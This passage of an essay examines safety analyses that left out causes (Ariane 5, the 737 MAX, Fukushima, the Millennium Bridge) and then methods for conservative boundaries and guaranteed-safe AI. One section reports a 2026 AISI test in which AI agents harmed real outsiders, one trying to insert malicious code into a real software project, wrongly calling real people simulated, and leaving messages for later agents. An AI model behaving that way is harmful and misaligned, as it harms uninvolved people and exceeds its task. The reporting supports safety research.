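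The software responded as if the hardware had failed and shut the unit down. The backup unit ran the same software and had shut down a twentieth of a second earlier. The main computer then read the failed unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

The analysis did not cover Ariane 5's trajectory because the project partners had agreed to leave it out of the units' specification, which the supplier followed. Checking the units against that specification would not have revealed the problem, just as with the verified software that failed at its interfaces.

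A simulation of the whole flight could have revealed the problem beforehand. The engineers had planned to include the real units in the simulation, but in 1992 they decided to use software models instead. They argued that the units would already have passed their own tests, that the test equipment couldn't generate precise enough signals, and that only a model could simulate failures. The Board considered these arguments technically valid, but objected that the simulation was also meant to test the whole system for its particular use. After the accident, investigators ran the units' software with the real trajectory and reproduced the failure.

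Furniss reported in *Flight International* that the corrective measures could cost up to $320 million and would delay the next flight well into 1997.

### How fast do pilots react?

Boeing's analysis of the 737 MAX carried over an assumption about people. The aircraft had software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from that sensor made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

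Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake. In line with the US regulator's guidance, it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds, using a procedure they knew from older 737s. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in September 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had imitated the unwanted movement but not the false sensor reading that caused it. On the accident flights, that reading also made the pilots' controls shake and set off warnings about airspeed and altitude. These alarms, which the tests had left out, made the dangerous command harder to diagnose.

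MCAS and the pilots also formed a feedback loop. When pilots used the electric trim to bring the nose back up, they reset MCAS, which could then activate again after five seconds. This happened more than twenty times on the first accident flight.

Some people at Boeing had seen the danger. According to the US House transportation committee's 2020 final report, a test pilot in a 2012 simulator session took more than ten seconds to respond and found the result catastrophic. In 2015 an engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. But Boeing wanted to avoid simulator training for pilots who already flew the 737, and had promised one airline $1 million off each aircraft if the MAX required it. Regulators around the world grounded the MAX after the second crash, and the US grounding lasted 20 months.

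### One flood and every power supply

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the power lines to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and the backup generators started as designed. Less than an hour later, a tsunami about 14 metres high reached the plant, where four of the six reactors stood 10 metres above the sea. The water disabled all but one of the generators, along with switchboards and batteries. Three reactors melted down because the operators could not cool them. About 150,000 people had to leave their homes, and in 2016 the government estimated the cost at 21.5 trillion yen, then roughly $190 billion.

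The plant's owner, TEPCO, had analysed a tsunami of up to 6.1 metres, but not a long loss of all power. The regulator's guidelines did not require designers to consider such a loss, on the assumption that somebody would soon restore the lines or repair the generators. That assumption is reasonable when lines and generators fail independently, but here one earthquake both cut the lines and caused the flood, much as one storm could raise the reservoir's inflow and block its gate.

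The investigation commission appointed by Japan's parliament reported in 2012 that TEPCO and the regulator had known since 2006 that a tsunami above ground level could knock out the power supply at the Fukushima Daiichi plant. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers applied a government body's earthquake forecast and calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres. Managers doubted the forecast and asked an engineering society to study the method before they built anything.

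### Walkers on a moving deck

London's Millennium Bridge, a footbridge over the Thames, opened on 10 June 2000 and began to sway sideways under the crowd. People held on to the railings to keep their balance. The bridge closed two days later and stayed closed for 20 months.

The designers of the London Millennium Bridge, the engineering firm Arup, had correctly predicted its vertical movement. As was normal practice, they had not allowed for the way people walk on a deck that is moving sideways. Belykh, Bocian and colleagues (2021), in *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation*, explain that a walker's sideways force is only about a tenth of the vertical one, and that engineers assumed the sideways forces of people walking out of step would be negligible.

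Out-of-step walkers do cancel each other out on a deck that stays still. Suppose two people push equally hard in opposite directions, and the deck then moves left. One person's leg now leans further from the vertical and pushes harder, while the other's leans less and pushes more gently. The net force points left, the way the deck is already going. Each walker therefore removes some of the damping that would otherwise stop the movement. If the bridge's own damping is $c_0$ and an average walker removes $s$, nothing is left when the number of walkers reaches

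$$N_{\text{crit}}=\frac{c_0}{s}.$$

For example, if each walker removes half a percent of the damping, the critical number is 200 walkers. A crowd of 190 causes little movement, but with 210 the swaying grows until people can no longer walk normally. Engineers who had only observed the bridge with smaller crowds would have no warning of this.

In Ingenia's *Stabilising the London Millennium Bridge*, two of Arup's engineers describe measuring the sideways force in tests with crowds on the bridge. They found that it was proportional to the deck's sideways speed, and used this to calculate how much damping to add. Arup attributed the force to people falling into step with the bridge. Belykh and colleagues argue that any such synchronisation was a consequence of the swaying and not its cause. The added damping worked whichever explanation is right, because Arup calculated it from the measured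 force.

Arup designed the 37 main dampers for two people per square metre, compared with at most 1.5 on opening day. Its tests support that design figure. They indicated that the force falls above about 1.8 people per square metre, because people packed that tightly have trouble walking.

Nobody had decided to leave this feedback out of the Millennium Bridge's analysis specifically. Engineers had described sideways swaying on a German footbridge in 1972, and demonstrators had made a road bridge in Auckland sway in 1975, but few bridge designers knew about these cases. According to Arup's *The Millennium Bridge*, the firm's investigation was the first to put a solution into the design codes.

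*The London Millennium Footbridge* (Dallard, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2001) concludes that the bridge's innovations were not to blame for the swaying. Arup was investigating its own bridge, so it had an interest in that conclusion. Dallard and colleagues found that enough walkers could cause the same swaying in any bridge with a sideways frequency below about 1.3 cycles per second. Belykh and colleagues agree that the problem is general, but add that this bridge's low weight and unusual flexibility made it more susceptible.

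### Real people outside a simulated network

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity test in which AI agents had to find protected data on a simulated network. AISI (2026) reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that some of the agents took unsanctioned actions against real people who had nothing to do with the test. In the most serious case, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project.

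AISI had isolated the agents from its other systems, and none of the agents tried to break out. But AISI had left internet access on, partly so that the agents could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' safeguards against misuse to measure what the models could do. The boundary protected AISI but nobody else, and effects on outsiders were omitted because the challenge was only about finding the data.

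An assumption carried over from weaker models helped cause the AISI incident. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had judged open access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It also had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because such instructions had not seemed necessary.

AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes 122 runs, in 10 of which agents affected real people or organisations. The runs were less separate than they looked, because one agent left public messages online that later agents found and used. AISI found no evidence of harm, partly because a human reviewer refused the code. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests until it had tightened access and added live monitoring.

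Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, found that the model itself often drew the boundary wrongly, calling real people outside the test simulated and giving invalid reasons for this. They then replayed the situation in a simulation and added evidence that the project's maintainer was a real person. With enough evidence, the model usually answered correctly when asked whether an attack would do harm, but it attacked just as often. Giving the model better information about the people outside the test was therefore not enough to protect them. AISI now holds that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

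### What did people already know?

| Case | Main type of failure | What people knew beforehand | Who set the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane 5 | Carried-over assumption | The new trajectory, but not its effect on the old software | The project partners, jointly |
| 737 MAX | Carried-over assumption, with an omitted cause | That a test pilot had responded too slowly | Boeing, following the regulator's guidance |
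| Fukushima Daiichi | Omitted cause | An estimate of 15.7 metres, and what a flood would do to the power supply | TEPCO and the regulator |
| Millennium Bridge | Feedback through the outside | That a few other bridges had swayed, which most designers hadn't heard | Normal design practice |
| AISI's test | Omitted effect | That the agents could reach the internet, but not that they would target people | AISI |

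At Fukushima and Boeing, people had identified the dangerous factor and left it out of the analysis anyway. Each analysis needed either someone with the authority to insist on including the factor or a rule that put the burden of proof on whoever wanted to exclude it. More brainstorming or a better theory of relevance would not have helped.

Ariane 5 is a mixed case because the partners deliberately excluded the new trajectory but did not know that it would make the software fail. They could have discovered the failure without anticipating it, by running the old software with the new trajectory. For the bridge, more knowledge would have prevented the accident, and other engineers already had that knowledge.

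### The objection from hindsight

Every analysis leaves something out, so after an accident investigators can always find an omission to blame. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who know an outcome overestimate how predictable it was. Hardly anyone investigates narrow analyses that no accident followed. The same unprotected variable, for example, did no harm on Ariane 4.

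Suppose investigators study ten accidents and find a serious-looking omission in the safety analysis for each. If omissions have nothing to do with accidents, but 90 percent of all safety analyses contain one that would look just as serious after an accident, the chance of finding one in all ten cases is 35 percent. If only half of all analyses contain one, the chance is 0.1 percent. We can't tell from the ten accidents whether the true share is closer to 90 percent or to half.

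The most convincing evidence would come from a sample of safety analyses that researchers chose before anyone knew the outcomes. Assessors would have to record what each analysis left out without knowing which systems had failed. The researchers would then compare the accident rates of systems with narrow and broad analyses.

Studies that code the causes of many accidents usually lack such a comparison group. The best known for control systems is *Out of Control*, by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which sorted 34 incidents by the stage at which the main cause arose. It attributed 44 percent to inadequate specification and 21 percent to changes made after the system entered service. Both figures fit the idea that boundaries matter, since a specification can omit a variable and a later change can invalidate an old assumption. But a wrong number can also make a specification inadequate,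 and the study did not count the control systems that worked.

How an accident is classified also depends on who classifies it. The inquiry board blamed the Ariane 5 failure on errors in the specification and design of the software. Le Lann (1996), in *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, disputed this and blamed the way the project had captured the requirements of the rocket and its environment. A study could therefore classify the accident as a software error or as the result of a boundary drawn too narrowly.

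Belykh and colleagues list at least 30 bridges that have swayed sideways under walkers, again without a list of bridges that stayed steady under similar crowds. That omission matters much less here because engineers understand the mechanism. They can calculate a bridge's critical number of walkers and check it with a test crowd, so they don't have to infer the danger from accidents alone.

Documents written before an accident also help, because hindsight can't have influenced them. But hindsight can still influence which of many old warnings we notice, and acting on a warning might not have prevented the accident. In 2022 Japan's Supreme Court ruled that the state was not liable for the Fukushima disaster, partly because a seawall designed for the forecast tsunami would probably not have kept out the real one.

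One event can test several boundaries. The Onagawa nuclear plant was closer to the epicentre of the 2011 earthquake than Fukushima Daiichi, and a tsunami of about 13 metres struck it. Its builders had placed it almost 15 metres above the sea, and it shut down safely. The comparison includes both a success and a failure, but two plants are a very small sample.

AI developers are better placed to count successes, because they can keep a record of every run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts for cases like AISI's. The search found four, all from tests in which the model had been told it had no internet access but a configuration error had connected it. Four in 481 million is a very low rate, but in most of those runs the model probably had no way to reach outsiders. In AISI's test, where every agent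 was supposed to have access, the figure was 10 in 122. Anthropic had first searched only the roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it believed the model could have reached the internet. That search missed a set of transcripts with internet access, and one of the four incidents was in that set.

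## How can one test whether a conclusion survives a larger model?

Engineers can look for omissions by deliberately enlarging the model, rather than leaving them for accident investigators to find. They prove the property, add a variable or distinction that the model left out, try the proof again, and record what changed.

### Enlarging the reservoir model

Suppose the engineers start with the original controller and add the debris to the model. The proof fails, and a verifier can return a counterexample, a sequence of events that breaks it. The proof holds again if the gate can always pass at least 2, so the engineers record that as a premise.

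The next model includes a forecast, which may be wrong by any amount. The operators now let the controller release up to 3 at levels between 50 and 95 if the forecast is for heavy inflow. From there the next level is at least 47 and below 96. From 95 upwards the controller requests 3 whatever the forecast, so the level still can't rise. The proof therefore holds without any limit on the forecast error.

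The conclusion would fail if the controller also relied on the forecast above 95. A series of wrong forecasts could then keep the release at 1 while the inflow was 2, and the level would rise from 95 to 101 in six hours. The engineers therefore record that no release at 95 or above may depend on the forecast.

Finally, the engineers add the river below the dam to the model. Nothing in the river affects the reservoir, so the old proof still works. But they can now state the missing requirement that the river stay within its banks, and the original controller violates it. If they forget to state it, no proof fails, so an engineer who records only whether the old proof still works would list the river as a harmless addition.

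Additions to the model can also interact. For example, one storm can both raise the inflow and block the gate. It is therefore better to vary all the added variables together, within their limits, than to test them one by one.

### Counterexample-guided refinement

Model checking, which verifies a property by searching all of a model's states, has an automated form of this procedure. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, in *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement*, start with a coarse model that allows everything the detailed design can do. The program then repeats these steps:

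1. It checks the property in the coarse model. If the property holds there, it also holds in the design, and the program stops.
2. Otherwise it takes the counterexample and replays it in the detailed design. If the design can follow it, the program has found a real error.
3. If the design can't follow it, the program finds the coarse state where the two part ways and splits that state, which removes the false counterexample.

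For a large class of properties, repeated refinement always ends in a proof or a real error. Clarke and colleagues tried it on a Fujitsu chip design with about 500 one-bit memory elements. Two other model checkers couldn't verify the design, but theirs found a subtle error after three refinements.

An earlier method by Robert Kurshan starts with the variables closest to the property, lets all the others take any value at any time, and adds them back only when a false counterexample requires it. This partly answers the question of when to stop. If a proof works while a variable can take any value, no added detail about that variable's behavior can break it. The forecast can be left unconstrained in this way if the controller ignores it above 95, but the gate's capacity can't, because the proof fails if the gate can be shut.

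Newer tools extract more information from each failure. *NeuroAbs* (2026), which speeds up the checking of chip designs, reduces a counterexample to the inputs that matter to identify which simplification to undo. *Tractable Verification of Model Transformations* (2026) adds back only the omitted rules that could apply to the counterexample.

All these methods need the detailed design, which chip makers have but dam owners don't. They also correct only models that allow too much behaviour. The first reservoir model allowed too little, so it would have passed at step 1 and nobody would have refined it. *A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Peper, Kapadia and colleagues, 2026) lists omitting feasible behaviour as one of four typical errors of inexperienced modellers. Its remedy is to calculate every possible next state from the system's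 equations, but this can't produce behaviour that the equations leave out.

### Agreement between models

Ecologists rarely have a detailed model to check a simpler one against. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, Levins (1966) proposed studying the same problem with several models that share a core assumption but simplify in different ways. He called a result that they all support a *robust theorem* and took their agreement as evidence that it is true.

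Levins also gave an example of a fragile result. In a standard model of population growth, a higher growth rate $r$ leads to a smaller average population when conditions vary. But suppose predators from outside the model remove a fixed share $p$ of the population per unit of time. The population then settles at

$$K\left(1-\frac{p}{r}\right),$$

where $K$ is the most the environment can support. If $K$ is 100 and $p$ is 0.1, raising $r$ from 0.2 to 0.5 raises the population from 50 to 80. One added term has reversed the conclusion.

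*Robustness Analysis* (Weisberg 2005) describes a result that survives in larger models. In the simplest model of predators and prey, the ratio of average predator numbers to average prey numbers is $rb/m$, where $r$ is the prey's growth rate, $m$ is the predators' death rate, and $b$ measures how well predators turn food into offspring. A pesticide that kills both species lowers $r$ and raises $m$, so the ratio falls and prey become relatively more common. This remains true if the modeller adds a limit on the prey population, and also if the modeller limits how much predators can eat. Other predictions of the simple model, such as endless regular cycles, disappear when the modeller adds the limit on prey.

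The philosophers Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that agreement between models isn't evidence about the world if all the models are false, or if nobody knows whether any is true. If at least one is true, then whatever they all imply is true. In *A Response to Orzack and Sober* (1993), Levins replied that observation still helps to choose the models' shared core and to test what follows from it. Weisberg answers that a robust theorem is a conditional claim that a certain structure produces a certain result, other things being equal, so somebody still has to find out whether the structure exists in the case at hand.

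I think Orzack and Sober's objection is decisive for safety proofs. Ten reservoir models that treat rain, evaporation and waves differently would all show that the dam is safe if none of them included debris. One model that allows everything the dam can do is more useful to an engineer than the same result from many models that don't. Robustness analysis can establish a conditional claim, for instance that the level stays below 100 in any model where the gate can always pass the largest inflow.

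Houkes, Seselja and Vaesen (2023) note that discovering that a result is fragile can be as valuable as confirming that it is robust, or more valuable. In the reservoir example, the failed proof revealed the requirement for the gate.

### Testing the model against the real system

*Conformance testing* gives a model and the system it describes the same inputs and checks that the system never does anything the model rules out. A vague model can pass too easily, since a model that rules nothing out always passes. *Tycho* (2026), an AI system that learns the rules of unfamiliar games, therefore sends a model back for repair if the model makes wrong predictions or too few.

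Even a precise model can pass every test and still lack a crucial rule. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín (2026) had language models write the rules of a chess-like game as a program. The program passed if it correctly predicted every move in about 40 random games. The written instructions left out an extra rule, under which the side with more pieces won if neither side had won after 100 moves. This rule decided only 2.5 percent of random games but about half of the games between competent players.

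If a rule appears in a share $r$ of random games, the chance that it appears in none of $N$ independent games is $(1-r)^N$, or about 36 percent here. In 9 of 20 attempts, the program matched every sampled move without containing the rule. A player that planned with one of these programs scored 34.5 percent, instead of about 50 percent, against an equally capable player that used the real rules.

Giving the GPT-5 language models more examples, including examples of the missing rule, did not lead them to infer it. Newer models may do better, but even a more capable model can't establish that a rule exists from data that never show it.

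Better tests can help expose a model's faults. Aguilar Martín built a small game and a faulty model of it. The model made no errors in 8,156 checks drawn from 2,000 random games, yet it lost every game it played. Replacing one of the random games with a game by a competent player exposed the fault. A model that an AI system will use for planning needs to be tested in the situations the system will seek out.

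### Checking proofs against a game

*Algebraic World Model* tests whether proofs, as well as predictions, carry over from a learned model to the real system. Its AI system, AWM, played ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that don't reveal their rules or goals. In one game, a block that can change size, teleport or shoot has to reach an exit without exceeding a budget. The researchers built two levels and searched the game's program exhaustively to find the smallest budget that allowed a win. They then set each level's budget one unit lower, so neither level could be won.

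AWM attempted each level three times and each time produced a computer-checked proof that nobody can win under the rules it had learned. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which had coding tools but not AWM's procedure, produced no such proof in twelve runs.

| Level | True lowest cost | Lowest cost in AWM's first proof | After feedback | Does the proof extend to the game? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 19 | 20 | 19 | Yes |
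| 4 | 19 | 19 | – | Yes |
| 4 | 19 | 19 | – | No |
| 5 | 36 | 37 | – | Yes |
| 5 | 36 | 36 | – | Yes |
| 5 | 36 | 47 | 37 | Yes |

(The researchers count 37 as correct because those runs charged one unit for the winning move, which is free in the game. AWM couldn't have discovered this on a level that nobody can win.)

All six first proofs were valid and correctly concluded that the level was unwinnable. But the minimum budgets of 20 and 47 were too high, because the learned rules lacked moves that the lowest-budget route uses. With a budget of 19, the model that gave 20 would have supported a proof that a winnable level was unwinnable.

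The researchers told AWM only that a more efficient win existed. AWM returned to the game and found that the block can collect fuel by growing onto it, and that terrain rather than limited range had stopped a shot. It then built new proofs from the corrected rules.

The researchers checked each proof against every move that the game's program allows within the budget. They could extend five of the six proofs to the game, but for the three on level 5 they first had to add moves that the learned models lacked, such as a blocked move that turns the block on the spot. The proof that failed had the correct cost of 19 from the start, even though its model missed a refund and let the block collect fuel where the game doesn't. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the model behind it is correct.

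An impossibility proof carries over from the model to the game if the model reproduces the easiest ways to win, even if it omits other things the game allows. If the level were winnable, the model would contain its easiest win, and the proof would be false. A safety proof could use the same condition with "overflow" in place of "win". This is less demanding than a full overapproximation, but someone has to know the easiest route to an overflow. In the reservoir example, that route involved debris, which the model lacked.

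The researchers could run these checks because they had the game's program, whereas nobody has such a program for a river. The search that set the budgets covered more than 900,000 configurations on level 4 alone.

Another of their experiments is easier to apply elsewhere. They planted one wrong rule in a correct model and asked Claude Opus 5.5 to find a move whose result in the game differed from the model's prediction. On level 4, it succeeded in 16 of 42 runs. With a list of the rules the proof used, it succeeded in 29, almost as many as the 30 when the researchers told it which rule was wrong. On the harder level 5, the list raised successes only from 1 to 3 of 21 runs. Engineers should therefore start with the premises their proof uses. At the reservoir, this would lead them to check the gate but not the campsite, which no premise mentions.

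### When to stop

Statisticians can use how often a search still finds something new to estimate how much it has missed. I. J. Good published one such method in 1953, based on an idea of Alan Turing's. The chance that the next find will be new is roughly the share of finds so far that have come up exactly once. If reviewers of the reservoir model suggest a variable 60 times and 12 variables come up only once, the next suggestion has about a 20 percent chance of being new.

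Another method compares lists of omitted variables that two teams make independently. If one team finds 20, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists, the estimated total is $20 \times 15 / 10 = 30$. The teams have found 25 between them, so about five remain. But if neither team knows the valley, the estimate leaves out variables that only someone who knows the valley would find.

These methods estimate how many more variables the same kind of search would find, but not how dangerous those variables are. Aguilar Martín's bound on undiscovered errors has a similar limit. If 2,000 random tests reveal no error, one can be 95 percent confident that at most about 0.15 percent of such tests would reveal one. But the faulty model that lost every game had also passed 2,000 random tests.

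Nuclear power offers a rare chance to compare a large risk analysis with experience. In 1975 the Rasmussen report, an American study, estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. By the end of 2011, the world's power reactors had run for roughly 14,000 reactor-years, so the estimate implies about 0.7 core-melt accidents. There had been three major ones, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima Daiichi. If the estimate were right for all reactors, the chance of three or more would be about 3 percent.

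This is suggestive but not conclusive. The study analysed two American plants, and Chernobyl's reactor had a very different design. The chance of at least two accidents is about 16 percent, so seeing two is not very surprising. A review panel had already concluded in 1978 that the study greatly understated its uncertainty, and that nobody can prove such an analysis complete. Decades of experience therefore give only a rough check on completeness, even in an industry that records its accidents carefully.

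### Who proposes the enlargements?

Language models can now suggest what a world model lacks. In *OPINE-World* (2026), a language model proposes the mechanics of an unfamiliar game, and each mismatch between the proposal and the game serves as a counterexample for the next version. This works well when errors in a proposal show up quickly in the game.

When the data can't show whether a proposed addition to the model is correct, the proposal rests on the language model's background knowledge. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026) studied systems that behave differently in some rarely visited region. Five of the AI-written models included an invented region of this kind, which their data neither supported nor could rule out. Such inventions are a problem in a model that people will trust, but they are useful as suggestions for what to add when testing a proof. An engineer can add a possible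 landslide to the reservoir model and check whether the proof still holds before any landslide happens.

Many harmless proposals are much less reassuring if they all come from one source. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the model still lacks a dangerous variable, and each proposal from an independent source has a 10 percent chance of identifying it if it exists. Twenty harmless proposals lower the probability that the model lacks such a variable to about 11 percent. Now suppose one AI makes all twenty, and there is a 50 percent chance that it would never think of this variable. If it could, each proposal has the same 10 percent chance of identifying it. Twenty harmless proposals then lower the probability only to about 36 percent, and further proposals from that AI could never lower it below 33 percent.

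The philosopher William Wimsatt, who developed Levins's idea, held that all such methods need at least partly independent sources. Several AI systems may not meet this requirement if they learned from similar data. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) warns that shared data and representations can make a world model and its evaluator fail together. If an AI system helped write the reservoir model, a mechanic who has cleared the gate or someone who camps by the river would be a better source of ideas for enlarging it.

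## What would a conservative boundary look like?

A model always leaves something out, however many people help to enlarge it. A *conservative boundary* is one for which the safety conclusion holds as long as everything outside the model stays within stated limits. Engineers don't have to predict what will happen outside the model, but they do have to justify the limits. These must be wide enough to cover what can actually happen, but not so wide that no controller can be proved safe.

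### Ranges and credal sets

The simplest way to build a conservative boundary is to let each outside variable take any value in its range, as the reservoir proof does with the inflow. But the proof then fails if the range includes even one value that the system can't tolerate, such as a completely shut gate, however rare that value is.

A credal set can bound the probability of the intolerable values without settling on one distribution. For example, it can contain both of the earlier debris models, one with independent hours and one in which blockages last for weeks. The verifier then reports the highest probability of an eleven-hour blockage under any model in the set, about one in a hundred, and the dam's owner decides whether that is acceptable.

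A credal set can also make room for causes that nobody has named. Suppose the engineers trust a distribution $P$, except for a chance of at most $\varepsilon$ that something outside the model takes over and does its worst. The highest probability of harm is then

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,P(\text{harm})+\varepsilon.$$

If $P(\text{harm})$ is 0.2 percent and $\varepsilon$ is 0.5 percent, the result is about 0.7 percent. This calculation uses Ord and colleagues' formula for the risk when an analysis may be flawed, and sets the unknown chance of catastrophe given a flaw to 1. The engineers no longer have to guess that chance, but they still have to justify $\varepsilon$.

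Dalrymple and colleagues allow world models to return credal sets, although none of their eight example applications uses one. They recommend nondeterministic models of people. These work for the upstream operator, whose small gate limits the release. But hardly any advice from an AI system would pass if the verifier had to allow for everything a reader might do with it.

### Six levels of world model

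Dalrymple and colleagues rank approaches to world modelling by how much safety each would provide if it succeeded.

| Level | World model | Example at the reservoir |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, so assumptions stay implicit in the training data | A controller trained on past seasons |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A neural network that predicts the water level |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested on whether it gives enough weight to models that people wrote | A program that proposes models of the river, checked against hydrologists' own |
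| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Equations that hydrologists and mechanics have checked line by line |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound abstractions of the laws of physics | Equations for the level, derived from the laws of fluid motion |
| 5 | None, because the specification holds in every possible world | A proof that the software never requests more than 2.5 |

Level 4 would prevent some omissions that Level 3 allows. Auditors can forget that water seeps through rock, but a proof that starts from the laws of physics must cover every way water can move. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that current theories are accurate enough for this in ordinary conditions, as long as the specification forbids the system from creating conditions in which the theories might fail. They expect the amount of computation to be the main difficulty.

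The laws of physics describe how a log drifts down a river, but not whether there is a log. A Level 4 proof therefore still needs limits on what is in the river at the start and what enters it later.

Dalrymple and colleagues also place models that engineers write by hand, such as those for aircraft controllers, at Level 4 or 5. That seems too generous. Engineers could easily have written the original reservoir model by hand, and it left out the debris.

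### Nothing passes without limits

Level 5 works for a claim about what the software requests, because the outside world doesn't affect those requests, but it can't work for a claim about harm that depends on an unbounded outside variable.

Let $h(u,v)$ be the harm that results when the system's output is $u$ and the outside variable is $v$, and let $H$ be the most harm the specification allows. Suppose that, for every output, the harm can exceed any number if $v$ is extreme enough.

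1. Take any output $u$. By assumption, there is a value $v_u$ for which $h(u,v_u)>H$.
2. To pass, $u$ would have to satisfy $h(u,v)\le H$ for every $v$, including $v_u$.
3. So $u$ fails, and since $u$ could be any output, they all do.

At the reservoir, for example, an inflow of $v_u = 101-x+u$ raises the level to 101 whatever amount $u$ the controller releases. A bigger gate or a better verifier wouldn't help, because the theorem the engineers want to prove is false. Adding probabilities doesn't help either if the credal set contains every distribution, since one of them makes the inflow $v_u$ certain.

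*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes the computer scientist Tom Dietterich, who has written that "safety in an open world cannot be proved" because a proof would require a perfect account of one's own uncertainty. The argument above supports the weaker conclusion that engineers can manage without a perfect account if they have limits that hold.

Those limits can come from evidence, such as river records, or from physics, such as how far floodwater can travel in an hour. The small-gain test in control engineering also requires a limit on the size of the omitted dynamics. Engineers can also create a limit by enforced isolation. For example, a steel stop that keeps the gate from passing more than 2.5 protects the campsite whatever command the software sends. Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that any specification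 of a concept like harm must be incomplete, and proposes physically enforced limits that don't depend on the state of the software.

Developers can also limit how much an AI system can communicate. If the system has to prove that its answer is correct and that no other answer is, its only choice is whether to answer, so it can convey at most one bit of its own. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests this as a defence against hidden messages. If 1,024 answers were acceptable, the system could convey ten bits by choosing among them. But requiring a unique answer limits only what the system can add to it, and the one correct release schedule could still flood the campsite.

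### Harm compared with doing nothing

A flood that would overwhelm any dam seems a poor reason to reject a controller. Ammann suggests a specification that limits the probability of a harmful outcome "relative to a do-nothing counterfactual", meaning what would have happened if the system had not acted. If $u_0$ stands for doing nothing, one version of this idea limits the difference

$$h(u,v)-h(u_0,v).$$

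Suppose doing nothing means keeping the gate shut. Releasing 3 leaves the reservoir 3 lower than doing nothing would, so it can't make an overflow worse, whatever the inflow.

The comparison removes only the harm that the system doesn't affect. If the outside can change the size of the system's effect without limit, the impossibility argument applies to the difference too. A release of 3 hurts nobody when the valley is empty but might hurt thousands during a festival, whereas a shut gate sends no water there. The engineers therefore still need a limit on the release or on the number of people in the valley.

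Someone also has to decide what counts as doing nothing. If it means keeping the reservoir's gate shut, the reservoir soon overflows, so almost any controller looks good by comparison. If it means leaving the old operators in charge, the verifier needs a model of the operators. The right choice may also change over time. Once people trust the dam enough to build houses on the floodplain, switching the controller off could be the most dangerous option.

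A limit on the total probability of harm can also hide a change in who bears the risk. Suppose the old operators would flood a farm in one year out of a hundred, and the new controller would flood the campsite instead, just as often. The probability of a harmful outcome is the same, but the campers face a new danger. Ammann leaves these choices open.

### Can anyone establish the limits?

Critics doubt that anyone could model the relevant parts of physics, biology and society well enough. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes and answers one of them, Andrew Dickson, who argues that a proof can cover only "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. When the Perseverance rover landed on Mars, for example, engineers had a guarantee about the lander's software, but it didn't cover the landing or even rule out a defective transistor in the lander's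 computer. Dickson also expects real-world proofs to need detailed and complete data about starting conditions.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds supports formal methods but thinks many papers claim too much for them. Hatfield-Dodds says of the framework that "you've just moved it around a bit", because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't.

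The defenders reply that a model can be correct without being exact. The claim that a temperature will stay below 50 can be true even if nobody knows the temperature, and proving it may not require complete data about the starting conditions. Martinez Suñe adds that the approach doesn't rely on a zero failure rate, since the specification can allow some probability of harm.

A conservative boundary is harder to draw in biology. Dickson thinks that predicting whether a virus is dangerous would require simulating a whole human body. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes checking only whether any of the virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell, by comparing each one with every protein on the cell's surface. This check would also reject some useful gene therapies, a typical drawback of a conservative test. But it covers only one route to harm. A sequence that codes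 for a toxin could be dangerous without entering any cell, so someone would have to show that the list of routes is complete.

Engineers can also design systems that are easier to verify. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a plan by two of them, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, to build complex systems from simple parts that each have their own proof, starting with sensors, memory and processors. The steel stop on the gate similarly changes the dam so that a simple model is correct.

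Hatfield-Dodds is right that the framework moves the problem, but that can be useful, because "the gate can always pass 2" is much easier to check than "this controller is safe". For a chatbot, the corresponding claim would be about everything its readers might do, which is harder to check than the original claim. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* concedes that the approach isn't promising for chatbots. It recommends it for fields with solid science and little chaos, such as electrical grids and supply chains, and argues that protecting them would limit the damage that hostile people or AI systems could do.

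That is a reasonable case for the research, but much of the demand for guarantees comes from worry about general AI systems, which work largely through language.

### ARIA's change of course

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body, has been trying to put the framework into practice through its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes an early phase, in which nine teams worked on guarantees for AI in safety-critical settings.

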